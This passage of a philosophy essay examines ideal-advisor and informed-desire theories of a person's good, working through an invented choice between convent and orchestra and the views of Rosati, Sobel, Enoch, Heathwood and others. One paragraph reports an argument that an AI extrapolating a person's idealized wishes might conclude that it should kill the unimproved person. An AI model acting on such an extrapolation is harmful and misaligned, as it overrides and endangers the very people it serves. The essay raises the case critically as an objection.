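Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats the problem as one of rational choice. He had struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, partly because he expected that becoming a parent might change what he valued. In an example close to Ana's, Aneri is choosing between training for the police and working as a conservation officer. Given her present values, she would find police work frustrating. But she would probably come to value conformity more through doing it, and the job would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation work suits her present ones.

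Pettigrew answers by taking a weighted average of the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves. In the simplest form, the value of an option *x* is *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + …, where each *u* is one self's utility and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights on *a* and *b*, Ana's options tie at 6. With weights of 0.6 on *a* and 0.4 on *b*, the order wins by 6.6 to 5.6. Swapping the weights makes music win by 6.4 to 5.4.

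These weights can't settle the comparison until the scales are fixed, because doubling *b*'s scale has the same effect as doubling *b*'s weight relative to *a*'s. Pettigrew therefore devotes a chapter to comparing utilities between selves. He considers the Zero-One Rule, which in its usual form gives each self's worst option a 0 and its best option a 1. If only the order and music are available, *a* gives the order 1 and music 0, *b* does the reverse, and the options tie. Suppose the jingles are then added, which *b* rates at 5 and *a* detests and rates at −1. After rescaling, *a* gives the order 1 and music 0.5, while *b* still gives the order 0 and music 1. Music now wins by 1.5 to 1, although neither self has changed its opinion of music or the order and neither would choose the jingles. Such a rule treats the selves evenly in one sense, but its result depends on which other options are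 on the list.

Even with the scales fixed, someone has to choose the weights. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who for years wanted to play in a band, no longer wants this at all, and now has to choose between a friend's band and a physics degree. It isn't obvious whether her abandoned ambition should count for anything. Pettigrew asks how a person should decide now, and for that purpose it may be reasonable for Ana to choose her own weights, much as she decides how much to save for old age. This is less helpful to an ideal advisor who has to settle a disagreement among Ana's standpoints. If Ana chooses the weights at twenty-six, her present standpoint determines how much all the others count, and at forty she might have chosen differently.

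### Counting only the attitudes of the person living the life

Bykvist would leave most of these ratings out. On his view, how good a life is for someone depends on how they feel about it while leading it. How they would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant to how good that life is for them. To compare two lives, we ask which one the person views more favourably while living it.

He supports this with cases in which a person's comparisons mislead. Suppose someone would rate two lives both at −20 if they led the first, and both at 20 if they led the second. They would be indifferent between the lives in either case, so their comparative preferences suggest that the lives are equally good. But they would detest living the first life and love living the second.

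In another case, a person leading the first of two lives would rate it 0 and the second −2. If they led the second instead, they would rate the first 8 and the second 6. They would prefer the first life either way, but they would be neutral about it while leading it, whereas they would favour the second while leading that one. Bykvist concludes that the second life is better for them, so even a preference that a person would hold in both lives doesn't settle which is better.

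For Ana, this means keeping the nun's 9 for the order and the violist's 8 for music and ignoring the other two numbers. The order wins if the two scales use the same unit, but music wins by 16 to 9 if *b*'s scale is doubled. Bykvist's method also needs a common zero, which adding did not, and he sets it at indifference. This lets him compare some lives without a common unit. If Ana would hate the orchestra while in it and love the convent while there, the convent is better for her however the scales are stretched. If she would favour both lives, he needs to compare how strongly she would favour each. He replies that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath, and that his opponents also need to compare strengths of preference across possible selves. That is a fair reply to his opponents, but it doesn't provide a way to decide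 whether *b*'s scale should be doubled.

Bykvist also assumes, to keep the problem manageable, that people hold each attitude with the same strength throughout a life. Ana's attitudes would change. If she was miserable in her second year as a novice and content at fifty, her earlier and later selves disagree about the same life, and the problem of too many voices arises again within that one life. Bykvist acknowledges that his theory doesn't deal with conflicts across time.

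Even if he solved that problem, his theory would not save the ideal-advisor view, because he thinks it is a mistake to look for a single vantage point from which to judge all of a person's lives. Ana-Plus could still collect the two ratings and report them to Ana, but Ana-Plus's preference between the lives would no longer determine which was better.

### A good that is vague in places

These objections may require too much precision. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* argues that a theory of well-being need not rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of "bald" shouldn't draw a sharp line between two heads that differ by a few hairs. If some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and some recommend the other, the commenter thinks it reasonable to call the lives incomparable. gwern makes the related point that Sobel assumes the advisor must never err, a standard no ethical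 system could meet.

The appeal to error works only if there is a right answer for the advisor to miss. Railton can say there is one, since he thinks the advisor's wants reflect facts about the person. A subjectivist will find this harder to say, because on that view the relevant desires make the answer right. The appeal to vagueness suits the subjectivist better. It also fits Sobel's view in 2009, fifteen years after he raised these objections, that informed-desire accounts were still the most plausible available.

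Still, Ana's case is unlike a borderline case of baldness, because each standpoint clearly favours one of her two lives. The theory would also tend to leave gaps where a choice changes what people care about, as with parenthood, religion or a vocation, and people have particular reason to want advice about those choices. A partial ranking survives. Both *a* and *b* prefer music to the jingles, so music beats the jingles however one sets the scales or the weights, although Bykvist would want to know how Ana would feel about each while doing it. On the convent and the orchestra, Ana-Plus could tell Ana only that the two are incomparable.

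## Why the actual person should care what the advisor wants

Even if Ana-Plus emerged from all those lives with a firm preference for the convent, Ana could still ask why that should matter to her. Rosati raised this question in 1995, before she argued that no advisor could compare such lives. For this part of her case, she granted that the advisor might exist.

### The blunt friend

As Norlin reports it, the argument has roughly four steps:

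1. Something can be good for a person only if it connects with what that person can care about.
2. To understand all of the person's options, the advisor may need emotional capacities that the person lacks.
3. An advisor with those capacities may care about different things.
4. The advisor may therefore want something for the person that leaves the person cold, and then the advisor's wanting it doesn't make it good for them.

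Philosophers call the first step internalism about a person's good. Railton can't easily reject it, because he holds a version of it himself. *Internalism and Prudential Value* (Hawkins 2019) quotes him calling the idea that a person's good might not engage that person at all "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good."

Rosati's example is a woman, here called Beth, who freely points out her friends' faults and failures. Her advisor, Beth-Plus, has to grasp how uncomfortable these remarks make the friends, and Rosati thinks this takes empathy with them. Beth-Plus has a great deal of empathy, so she winces at the remarks and wants Beth to stop making them. Beth, who has very little, hears this advice and doesn't care.

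Beth-Plus could want this for two reasons, but only the second helps the argument. She may want Beth to keep quiet for the friends' sake, which is considerate but doesn't concern Beth's own good. Or she may think Beth is missing something, perhaps the closeness of friends who share each other's feelings. But Beth may have no interest in that kind of closeness.

Norlin's comparison with the chocolate-hater and her chocolate-obsessed self is weaker than the case it illustrates. Railton's advisor takes the person's tastes into account, as Lonnie-Plus did, so a competent chocolate-loving advisor would order the chocolate-hater something else. Beth-Plus can't set her empathy aside so easily, because it affects what she thinks can be missing from a life. She knows that Beth, as she is, would get little from tender friendships, but she may still conclude that Beth should want to become someone who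 would get a lot from them.

### When the person has to be able to care

Taken literally, the first step implies that nothing is good for a severely depressed person who cares about nothing. Rosati therefore asks what someone could care about under "ordinary optimal conditions". Norlin summarizes these as being free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Lonnie passes this test because he only needs to hear that he is dehydrated. Beth may not, since she could be calm, know exactly how her friends feel, and still not mind.

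In 1996 Rosati defended a form of internalism she called two-tier internalism. The first tier requires that, under some conditions, the person would care about the thing for her actual self. The second requires that, under ordinary optimal conditions, she would care about what she would want under the first tier's conditions. The second tier matters more here because it allows the advisor to differ from the person, as long as the person, thinking calmly, would care what the advisor wanted. Ana would probably want to know what she would choose after a month as a guest of the order, but she might not care what she would choose after living thousands of lives, most of them nothing like hers.

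Norlin leaves aside whether ordinary people would care what their advisors wanted, because he considers it an empirical question. If he is right, the answer probably varies from person to person. Someone who has always wanted to see life from every side might defer to a fully informed self immediately, while Beth would not. That would be awkward for Railton, whose definition is supposed to apply to everyone.

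In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Robert Noggle quotes the philosopher Mark Johnston's point that people who learn that an ideal observer of their lives would value things differently can reply "So what?" without showing any contempt for reason or value. Noggle adds that people with a deep commitment will usually not believe that an ideal version of themselves would give it up, because valuing something involves thinking it really is valuable. If Ana has built her life around music and learns that her idealized advisor, Ana-Plus, prefers the convent, she may doubt the idealization procedure before she doubts the value of music. That would not be unreasonable, since the advisor's preference can depend heavily on how she acquired her information.

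### An advisor who thinks the person better off dead

Sobel describes an advisor whose wishes a person would have even more reason to reject. After experiencing far richer lives, the advisor might decide that someone as limited as the actual person would be better off dead. crazy88's post compares this to imagining your own life after an accident that causes severe mental damage. You may be unable to judge that life fairly because you keep comparing it with the one you have now. Ana-Plus might misjudge Ana's present life for the same reason.

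The objection is compatible with death sometimes being good for a person, and an advisor who recommended it to someone in hopeless agony might be right. Sobel worries that the advisor responds to how far the actual person's life falls below the lives she has known, when she should respond to how good that person's life is. Ana's life could be happy and full of things she values, and Ana-Plus might still find the drop unbearable. Railton's formula doesn't prevent this, because it has the advisor consider being in Ana's circumstances, which is likely to make the loss more vivid.

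gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, dismisses the idea that the ideal judge would despise people and wish them dead as an obvious anthropomorphism. This is fair if the judge is just a procedure for ranking lives. But Ana-Plus is supposed to be a version of Ana, and her verdict is supposed to count because of that. If she keeps enough of Ana's psychology to speak for her, she may also keep the human tendency to judge by contrast.

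A defender might say instead that a fully informed advisor would know about this tendency and correct for it. But Ana-Plus would then need to know how favourably she would regard Ana's life without the contrast, and she can't learn that from her own reactions. She could consult an independent measure of how good Ana's life is, but Railton's definition was meant to supply that measure. She could also reason as though she had always been in Ana's condition, a fix proposed for the similar case of the advisor who would rather die than become stupider. She would then have no decline to dread, but she would have to ignore much of what she learned from the other lives.

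crazy88's post applies the objection to personal extrapolated volition as well. An AI that worked out what someone would want after enough improvement might find that this volition endorses killing the unimproved person. It is hard to imagine Ana, calm and reasonably well informed, taking such a wish as guidance about her own good.

### Ideals the person already has

Beaulieu replies to Rosati directly, and his point that people's ideals belong to their current motivations also helps explain the advisor's authority. If Beth thinks of herself as a loyal friend and would like to be a better one, Beth-Plus's advice appeals to something she already cares about. She might well listen even though she can't feel what Beth-Plus feels. Many people are probably like Beth, since people often admire traits they lack.

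But Beth might instead pride herself on her frankness. She might think that most people are cowards about the truth and that her friends are lucky to know someone who isn't. Her ideals then give her a reason to ignore Beth-Plus. Beaulieu's reply works for people whose ideals favor listening to their advisors, but the idealization procedure doesn't guarantee that a person's ideals will.

Beaulieu also argues that full information would change a person's motivations in beneficial ways, so the person has no reason to distrust the result. It is unclear what "beneficial" means here. If the changes are improvements by Beth's present standards, the argument depends on her ideals again. If they are improvements by Beth-Plus's standards, Beth can ask why those standards should matter to her. If they are simply good for Beth, the argument relies on the notion that a full-information account is meant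 to define. gwern reports that Tupa, too, thinks idealized versions of a person can meet Rosati's internalist requirement. Some surely can, including Lonnie-Plus, but the theory requires that the fully informed version meet it.

### An advisor who keeps the person's basic desires

Another way to answer Rosati is to limit how far the advisor may differ from the person. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, develops such an advisor, though her subject is reasons for action, not well-being. She starts from Bernard Williams's view that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from their existing motivations. Williams calls such reasons internal, as opposed to external reasons, which would hold whatever the person's motivations were.

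Tubert discusses a squash player who has just lost badly and is furious enough to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational player would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walked over, she couldn't stop herself from hitting her opponent, so a sensible advisor would want her to leave the court and calm down. The advisor has to take into account the player's actual anger and poor self-control.

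Some desires have to remain fixed in the same way, and Tubert proposes a rule for choosing them. A motivated desire depends on another desire through reasoning. Someone may want to take the number 5 bus because they want to go to the beach and believe the bus goes there. An unmotivated desire has no such basis, as when a person wakes up wanting to be at the beach. The advisor can correct the desire for the bus if the bus goes somewhere else, but she has to accept the desire for the beach. On Tubert's definition, a person has a reason to do something in their circumstances if and only if a version of them who deliberates soundly would advise it. Those circumstances include what the person can do and their unmotivated desires.

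Philip Pettit and Michael Smith had argued that the advisor model could also yield external reasons. Tubert replies that it can't, because the advisor is too closely tied to the actual person's psychology. If so, the advice can't be as alien as Rosati fears. Beth-Plus may feel the friends' discomfort keenly, but she can use it only as information when she advises Beth. If Beth wants to keep her friends and her remarks are driving them away, she has a reason to stop. The same rule would help with Sobel's objection. If Ana simply wants to go on living, Ana-Plus has to treat that desire as fixed, however dismal Ana's life looks to her.

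Tubert's reply succeeds, but for a different advisor from Railton's. Her advisor makes no mistakes in reasoning and has the relevant information, but doesn't revise the person's most basic desires. If Beth has no unmotivated desire that closeness would satisfy, Beth-Plus can't recommend it, even if Beth would treasure it once she had it. A defender could reply that closeness would satisfy a more general underlying desire, such as a desire to enjoy life. But in Noggle's example, a modest wish for a minor political career might be satisfied by converting to an extreme racist ideology and rising through the Ku Klux Klan, and hardly anyone would say that this would be good for everyone who has the wish. The defender therefore has to rule out some of the ways a person could change to satisfy a general desire, and Tubert's distinction between motivated and unmotivated desires was not designed to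 do that.

Sušnik discusses a further objection from Robert Johnson and Sobel. Internalists who adjust their view to handle cases like the moviegoer's, where people have a reason only because they are not ideal, may no longer be able to explain how a reason could move the person to act. Beth may have a reason to ask her friends how they feel because she is so bad at telling. If she is also unable to see that she is bad at it, she can ask them, but not for that reason. The squash player may have the same trouble, since someone that angry can walk off the court without being able to recognize that she is dangerous. Tubert responds by refining the requirement that a reason be able to explain action. Some refinement seems necessary, because people can be able to follow advice without being able to see the point of it.

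### Dropping the requirement, or narrowing it

In *Internalism about a person's good*, Sarch (2010) attacks Rosati's first premise. He argues that none of her five arguments for internalism succeeds. He agrees with her that two-tier internalism best expresses the internalist intuition, but argues that it is false because no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it. If he is right, Beth's inability to care about what Beth-Plus wants for her doesn't show that it isn't good for her.

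This would help someone who thinks that friendship or knowledge is good for people whether or not they could ever care about it. It helps Railton much less, because he builds the advisor out of Ana's own psychology, and he does so because he thinks her good must be able to engage her. Without that requirement, it is hard to say why her good should depend on what Ana-Plus wants when a wise stranger might know just as much about good lives. It is even harder to answer David Enoch's question of why anyone should idealize a person's wants at all.

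Hawkins keeps internalism but restricts it to goods that a person already has. She imagines Samia, a newspaper writer who gets no pleasure from writing, finds it depressing and draining, and sees no value in it. It is very hard to believe that being a writer is intrinsically good for Samia now. Hawkins concludes that something can be an intrinsic good for a person at a given time only if she responds positively to it then or has an ongoing attachment to it. If she doesn't know about it, it must be something she would have responded to positively had she known. Goods that a person might have in the future need not motivate her beforehand, so her best choice could be one that she "does not recognize as good at all".

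On this view, learning empathy could be good for Beth even if the prospect bores her, as long as she would value the resulting friendships once she had them. This preserves the thought behind Rosati's argument, since nobody gets a good life from things they don't care about while living it. It is probably the most promising of the replies that leave Railton's advisor fully informed. It explains how the advice could be correct, but gives Beth little reason to believe it now. It also doesn't help Ana choose, because she would come to love either life. Hawkins offers only a necessary condition, so it doesn't follow that whatever a person comes to love, such as a cult, is good for them.

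Hawkins doesn't argue for internalism, and thinks philosophers have conflicting intuitions about it that apparently can't be reconciled. Anyone who shares Sarch's doubts can therefore reject Hawkins's version too. But most defenders of an ideal advisor found the idea attractive because of the internalist intuition, so they can't consistently abandon that intuition when Rosati uses it to argue against them.

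### Informing people only as far as they can take in

The remaining option is the less informed advisor that Norlin thought Rosati might accept, one who knows only what the person is capable of knowing. He explains the choice by analogy with colour. On a standard account, something is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. A similar account of someone's good would naturally use that person herself, well informed about her options but not all-knowing. If Norlin meant this as a complete theory of a person's good, he was probably wrong to think Rosati might accept it, since she writes in a later article that there are "pretty conclusive reasons to reject" any desire theory of welfare. The proposal still deserves attention because it seems to answer her first argument.

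A limited advisor has more authority. Suppose one tells Ana that the orchestra is nearly bankrupt and that her tendons are unlikely to last ten years. Ana can understand both facts and see how they bear on things she already wants. It would be strange for her to reply "So what?" to an advisor who cares about the same things she does and has read the accounts and the medical scans. A limited advisor also hasn't lived the extraordinary lives that might make Ana's look worthless.

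How much error the advisor can still correct depends on where the limit lies. Suppose the convent's well contains a poison that no existing test can detect. If the advisor has only the information available to Ana, as in Rosati's ordinary optimal conditions, she may send Ana to the convent, where the water will slowly poison her. It is absurd to say that this would be good for Ana because nobody could have known about the poison. Loeb made a similar complaint about Brandt's test. Norlin's wording avoids this problem, because Ana is capable of understanding that the water is poisonous if someone tells her.

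The word "capable" raises a different problem, though, because it's unclear whether it covers what Beth could learn to do. She can't empathize with her friends today, but she might learn to over ten years with a patient teacher. If such training counts, the limited advisor could end up nearly as unlike Beth as Beth-Plus was, but if it doesn't, the advisor will never find out what Beth is missing.

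Noggle gives a more principled limit. He pictures a person's beliefs and desires as a web. Near the centre are the convictions, values and projects around which the person has organized the rest, and these make them who they are. Whims and particular wants lie at the edge, and he would correct only those. For example, Cathy avoids getting a cat only because she wrongly thinks she is allergic, and Dave is lonely but has never realized what good companions cats can be. Informing them changes what they want without changing who they are. Noggle thinks this restriction also leaves enough of the person to settle what they would want, whereas there may be no fact about what he would want if he became a Jesuit monk.

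Rosati tested the proposal with a man whom Noggle calls Randy. Randy has memorized Ayn Rand's *The Virtue of Selfishness* and organized his life around it. He has trouble keeping friends, his family find him rude and dogmatic, and he would like to be less isolated. His deepest commitment seems to be making his life worse, but a limited advisor has to leave it in place. Noggle answers that if Randy's wish for friendship is also central to him, two of his central values conflict. Randy can then ask which to keep while relying on most of what he cares about.

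This works because Randy is lonely. If he were content with his isolation, his limited advisor would have no basis for recommending friendship, even if he would have loved it. A more troubling case is a woman whose upbringing has convinced her that her own talents don't matter and that she exists to serve her family. If that conviction is central to her outlook, her limited advisor will correct her mistakes about bus timetables and household budgets and help her serve more efficiently. A fully informed advisor might give her better advice, but someone with her convictions might not listen to it.

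Noggle can say that these questions are no longer about well-being. He compares asking what would make a particular person's life go well to choosing a move in chess, and asking what kind of person to become to choosing which game to play. He thinks people typically approach the second kind of question by appealing to moral ideals and ideals of an admirable life. He also accepts that the web has no sharp line between its centre and its edge, so the first kind of question shades gradually into the second. Ana's choice is probably much closer to the second kind, since either life would change much of what she cares about. A limited advisor could give her the facts, but she would then have to decide for herself what kind of person to become.

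## Whether a person's wants should be idealized at all

Railton would revise all of Ana's wants in light of full information before using them to determine what is good for her, while Noggle would correct only those at the edge of her web. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what justifies a subjectivist in correcting any of them. If Ana's attitudes make things good for her, it is hard to see what could be wrong with the attitudes she already has.

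### The watch and the time

As Sobel reports the argument, Enoch starts from a case where idealizing clearly makes sense. People who want to know the time can make their watch more reliable by charging its battery or cleaning its mechanism. They have reason to do so because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, so that it was noon because the hands pointed to twelve, the watch would always be right, and charging the battery couldn't make it more accurate.

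Subjectivists think a person's good depends on that person's attitudes in roughly this second way. On the idealizing version of the view, as Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* defines it, something is intrinsically valuable, relative to a person, if and only if, *and because*, the person would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealization procedure. Enoch's dilemma depends on the words "and because".

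A subjectivist who keeps those words has no reason like the one in the watch example to improve anyone's attitudes, and might as well count the attitudes people actually have. But then drinking the bleach seems to be good for whoever wants to drink it. If the subjectivist drops the words, idealizing makes sense again, since facts, experience and calm might make Ana-Plus better at detecting what is good for Ana. But whatever she detected would be good for Ana regardless of what either of them wanted. Her verdict would count because she was an expert on value, as the surgeon was an expert on tendons, rather than because it was Ana's own, and any equally reliable expert would do just as well.

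Railton comes close to accepting this when he compares the advisor to a physicist, whose estimates reflect the facts without making them true. Lonnie-Plus's verdicts reflect facts about Lonnie's own body and tastes, so he is at least an expert on Lonnie and not just on value in general. But a doctor who knew as much about Lonnie would reach the same verdict with the same authority.

### Four reasons for idealizing

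Enoch considers four ways a subjectivist might justify idealizing. One is the rationale that applies to a watch, which we want in good working order so that it tells the time accurately. He calls this the natural rationale, but it is available only to people who think there is an independent truth to detect.

Another reason to idealize is that it gives the right answers. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that one could in principle devise many theories that fit our judgments about cases, so a good theory needs more than that fit. Adjusting people's desires until they match what we already believed to be good for them looks like rigging. Sobel finds this an odd diagnosis. Critics of full-information accounts often complain that nobody could know what a highly idealized person would want, and someone who wanted to guarantee particular answers would be unlikely to choose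 such an unpredictable procedure. Sobel is probably right about the philosophers' motives, but a procedure can lack a rationale even if nobody rigged it.

The third rationale comes from David Lewis and appeals to ordinary practice. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust the resulting desires more than their earlier ones. Enoch accepts that people do this, but he thinks common sense treats value as already there to be found, so the best explanation of the practice is that people believe imagining things vividly helps them find it.

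The remaining rationale for idealizing is revisionary. A philosopher can accept that common sense is confused about value and offer a replacement that keeps the parts of ordinary practice worth keeping, including the habit of trusting informed desires. Enoch concedes that his arguments don't damage this position, though he doesn't endorse it. Sobel points out that this is a large concession, because Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

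The revisionary answer has a drawback for Ana. She wanted to know which life would be good for her, and a revisionist answers using a new and supposedly better sense of "good". She may be happy with the substitution, but she needs a reason to accept it, which again raises Rosati's question about why she should care what Ana-Plus wants.

### Information without a right answer

Sobel thinks Enoch missed the best rationale for idealizing wants, which is that an informed desire is for the option as it really is. The same rationale underlies the demand for a perfect forecast. Sobel ties it to the simplest subjectivist thought, that getting something benefits people if they want it. Before applying that thought to the woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, one has to ask whether the marriage she would get is the thing she wants. Sobel claims that her desire is more truly a desire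 for that marriage if it would survive an accurate view of it, though he doesn't deny that, in an ordinary sense, she wants to marry him.

On this view the idealization does aim at an independent truth, as charging the watch does, but that truth is only about what the marriage would be like and leaves open what she should feel about it. Sobel's ice cream tasting shows how this could work. The organizers can make sure that tasters are equally hungry for every flavour and that no one still tastes toothpaste, and they can run the test double-blind. Nobody has to know in advance which flavour will win, or believe that the taster ought to prefer a particular one. Arthur Ripstein, another critic, had written that there is no way to choose between idealizations without looking at their results. But the organizers can defend each rule by saying that it gives the taster a more accurate impression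 of the ice cream.

Sobel mentions a further rationale for idealizing wants, in the spirit of Hume, that people whose desires rest on accurate information are more rational. He sets it aside because it doesn't fit what subjectivists have proposed. Williams, for example, asked only that people have no false beliefs.

Sobel also disputes who has to justify what. Enoch thinks subjectivists have a default reason to count actual desires, because the concerns behind their theories are about actual people. Railton wanted a person's good to engage that person, and Williams wanted reasons to be able to explain what people do. Enoch allows that if these concerns didn't favour actual desires over informed ones, getting the right answers would be reason enough to idealize. So Sobel only has to show that the concerns are neutral between the two. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream, but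 would love it, need not feel alienated from it. It would also be strange for a visitor to refuse to ask local people which restaurants are good on the grounds that any resulting desire would be alien. Williams required only that a reason be *capable* of motivating someone. If reasons had to motivate people as they are, nobody could fail to be moved by a reason they had.

These examples make Enoch's default hard to accept, at least for ice cream and restaurants. They help less with Ana's case because, as Rosati observed, trying a flavour doesn't change the taster's tastes. Sobel's rationale is a good reason to show Ana what the convent is like, but not to replace the standards by which she judges it. If we can't show her without replacing those standards, the rationale doesn't settle whether we should.

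### Enoch's rejoinder and Dorsey's proposal

Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel's reply. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he repeats that philosophers who reduce normative truths to our responses rarely count all of our actual responses, and instead privilege some of them. One can raise this point against Sobel's answer. The answer explains fairly well why the woman's desire to marry should count for less, since the marriage she wants isn't on offer. It explains less well why a desire that someone doesn't have should count at all. A person who has never thought about pineapple has no mistaken desire for information to correct. Sobel could say that the lack of desire also reflects ignorance of what pineapple is like, but subjectivists who say this give weight to an attitude that nobody has.

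Dorsey criticizes both sides for overlooking that idealization can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. He argues that the core idea of subjectivism requires idealizing a person's favourable attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists think.

Suppose an interviewer asks Ana what she values, lets her sleep on it, then asks again and points out where she has contradicted herself. This improves her *reports* of her attitudes. Enoch's natural rationale for idealizing, that better conditions help us detect an independent truth, fully supports this, because there is a truth about what Ana values whether or not she reports it correctly. Giving her thirty simulated years in a convent to find out what she would come to value is different. The natural rationale doesn't support that unless there is some further truth for her new attitudes to detect. An advisor who did only the interviewer's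 job would have a much better claim to speak for Ana than Ana-Plus, her idealized counterpart, though that advisor could tell Ana much less.

### The comparison with colour

In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) answers Enoch by comparing reasons to colours. He writes about normative reasons, the considerations that count in favour of doing something, but Sobel thinks the issues are similar enough for arguments about well-being to carry over. On Jurjako's account, a fact is a reason for someone to act if and only if that person, when rational, is disposed to act on it.

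On an influential view, colours, too, depend on those who see them. Suppose lettuce is green partly because ordinary perceivers would judge it green in normal light. A shopper still has good reason to distrust how a green coat looks under a red lamp and to take it to the window. If this is right, Enoch's watch example is misleading, because the conditions of a response can matter even when the response determines the fact. Jurjako argues that idealization needs only a difference between how things seem and how they are, so that people can be wrong about their reasons.

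In a 2026 issue of the journal *Prolegomena*, Jurjako replies to four commentators on his 2024 book. Attila Tanyi doubts that the comparison between reasons and colours holds. People can revise their view of what colours are without losing anything important, but if reasons turn out to depend on us, they may stop being normative, which would eliminate reasons instead of revising our view of them. Jurjako replies that he explains reasons in terms of rationality and doesn't try to reduce rationality to purely descriptive facts, so something normative remains. Voin Milevski worries that if correct judgments are just those a rational person would endorse, nothing independent separates correct judgments from incorrect ones. Jurjako responds by distinguishing what makes something a reason from how people find out about it, as one would with colour.

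Yifan Sun objects that a revised practice should preserve whatever gave the old one its point, and that moral reasons may lose their point if they no longer bind everyone regardless of what they want. Jurjako suspects that moral practice would survive, though he knows of no studies that test this. Sun's worry is much weaker when applied to a person's good, since few people would be surprised that whether the orchestra is good for Ana depends partly on what Ana is like.

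Jurjako also has a reply that requires no revision, citing surveys suggesting that ordinary people are not clearly committed to objective values, which would undermine Enoch's treatment of ordinary practice. Tanyi complains that such surveys collect unreflective answers, and Sun thinks the results are neutral. Jurjako answers that newer studies elicit more considered judgments, and that neutral results are enough for him because Enoch is the one who claimed that common sense favors objective values. But the surveys are typically about morality, so they provide little evidence of how people think about their own good.

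Even if the comparison succeeds, it supports a fairly modest advisor. Normal light is the light people ordinarily see by, and a thing's colour doesn't depend on how it looks in the best view anyone could have. A drop of blood looks mostly clear under a strong microscope, but nobody concludes that it was never red. An advisor who remembers thousands of lives is more like the microscope than like normal light. For Ana, the equivalent of normal light would be to discount what she wants when she is drunk, panicking or misinformed about the orchestra's finances. This is close to the limited advisor that Norlin defended with his own colour analogy.

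### Leaving wants as they are

One could instead give up idealizing. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, argues that people's well-being consists in getting what they actually desire. He thinks philosophers move to informed desires because they assume that desires based on false beliefs are irrelevant to well-being and that ignorance shouldn't stop a desire from counting. He rejects both assumptions and holds that the simple theory has a principled way of dealing with desires based on false beliefs.

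Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, develops a theory of this kind. It counts only basic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. Satisfying one adds well-being equal to the desire's intensity, frustrating one subtracts the same amount, and the value of a life is the sum. Heathwood also requires *concurrence*: a desire counts as satisfied only while the person has it.

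Heathwood's main example is a thirsty person who wants to drink from a river without knowing that it is polluted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the desire to quench the thirst has an intensity of 5 and that the illness would frustrate other desires with a total intensity of 40. Drinking then scores 5 − 40 = −35, and staying thirsty scores −5. The theory correctly implies that drinking would be worse for the person overall, even though it counts only desires the person actually has or will have. Heathwood still holds that quenching the thirst is good in itself. He compares the few minutes after drinking, before any sickness starts, with the same minutes spent thirsty, and most people would probably agree that the minutes after drinking are better.

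The bleach case is even easier. The person wants the contents of the glass only because they believe it holds water, so that want isn't basic and doesn't count. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, treats a similar case from Williams in much the same way. A man who wants a gin and tonic has unknowingly picked up a glass of petrol. Reitsma distinguishes whether drinking it is advisable from whether the man has reasoned well. He has reasoned well, like a hurried traveller who takes the shortest road with no way of knowing that it is flooded, but drinking is inadvisable because petrol won't satisfy his desire for gin.

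Reitsma thinks that imagining an informed version of the drinker would only cause trouble. He quotes a case from Donald Hubin, similar to the snail case, in which learning some number theory makes a person want to put pebbles in their navel, and adds a more ordinary one. If the drinker thought hard about the chance that a waiter is dishonest, he might get scared and never want to order in a bar again, but that hardly shows that he has no reason to get a real gin and tonic now.

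Jurjako replies that Reitsma is idealizing without noticing, since it is hard to see what "advisable" could mean except what a better-informed version of the man who wants gin would advise. This doesn't seem right. Petrol won't satisfy a desire for gin because of facts about petrol and gin, and a chemist could report this without imagining any version of the drinker. Jurjako has a stronger objection when he asks why basic desires should be exempt from revision, given that people do revise them on reflection and that their motives include ideals about how the world should be. Enoch similarly asks Hubin, who wants to count only intrinsic desires, why some of a person's actual desires should count and not others.

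### The unsuitable marriage

The marriage is a harder case than the bleach, because the woman may want to be married to her sweetheart for its own sake. Heathwood's concurrence requirement helps if she stops wanting the marriage once she has it, since on his theory getting something you no longer want adds nothing to your life. Sidgwick compared such things to Dead Sea apples, which turn to dust and ashes in the mouth. A bad marriage would also frustrate many of her other desires, such as for affection and peace at home.

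But if she still wants to be his wife, strongly enough to outweigh the quarrels and the loneliness, the theory implies that the marriage is good for her. Heathwood accepts a similar result for someone who buys a gadget after watching a late-night infomercial. He thinks it is paternalistic to deny that the buyer is better off if they can afford the gadget and are still pleased with it when it arrives. Many people will find this harder to accept about a marriage.

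Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting What You Want*, suggest another way to handle the case. They argue that people can want something even if some ways of getting it wouldn't satisfy their desire. Millie wants to drink milk, but drinking spoiled milk wouldn't give her what she wants. Likewise, the woman may have no desire that a doomed marriage would satisfy. This resembles Sobel's mismatch, except that the limits are already part of what she wants, so nobody has to consult an informed version of her. But it is hard to decide how much of what she pictures belongs to the desire. If all of it does, hardly any marriage could satisfy her.

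The simple theory can therefore handle the bleach and most versions of the marriage. It can even handle the pineapple, because someone who tries it and loves it will then have a desire that eating it satisfies. Philosophers usually introduce idealization with cases of plain ignorance, but if the simple theory handles those, they have to defend idealization with cases where someone's basic desires are themselves at fault. Sobel has a rationale for correcting a desire that misrepresents its object, but anyone who wants to change what Ana fundamentally cares about needs a different rationale.

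Those who refuse to idealize face problems too. They still have to compare Ana's life as a nun with her life as a violist, and adding up the satisfactions in each requires a common scale for intensity, just as adding up her standpoints did. Someone would also still have to forecast how satisfied Ana would be in each life, though a stranger with good evidence could do this without having to speak for her. The harder case for them is the woman whose upbringing has taught her that she exists to serve her family. If she gets what she wants and goes on wanting it, the simple theory gives grounds for criticizing her life only if another life would have satisfied her more.

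## Who decides how the person is idealized

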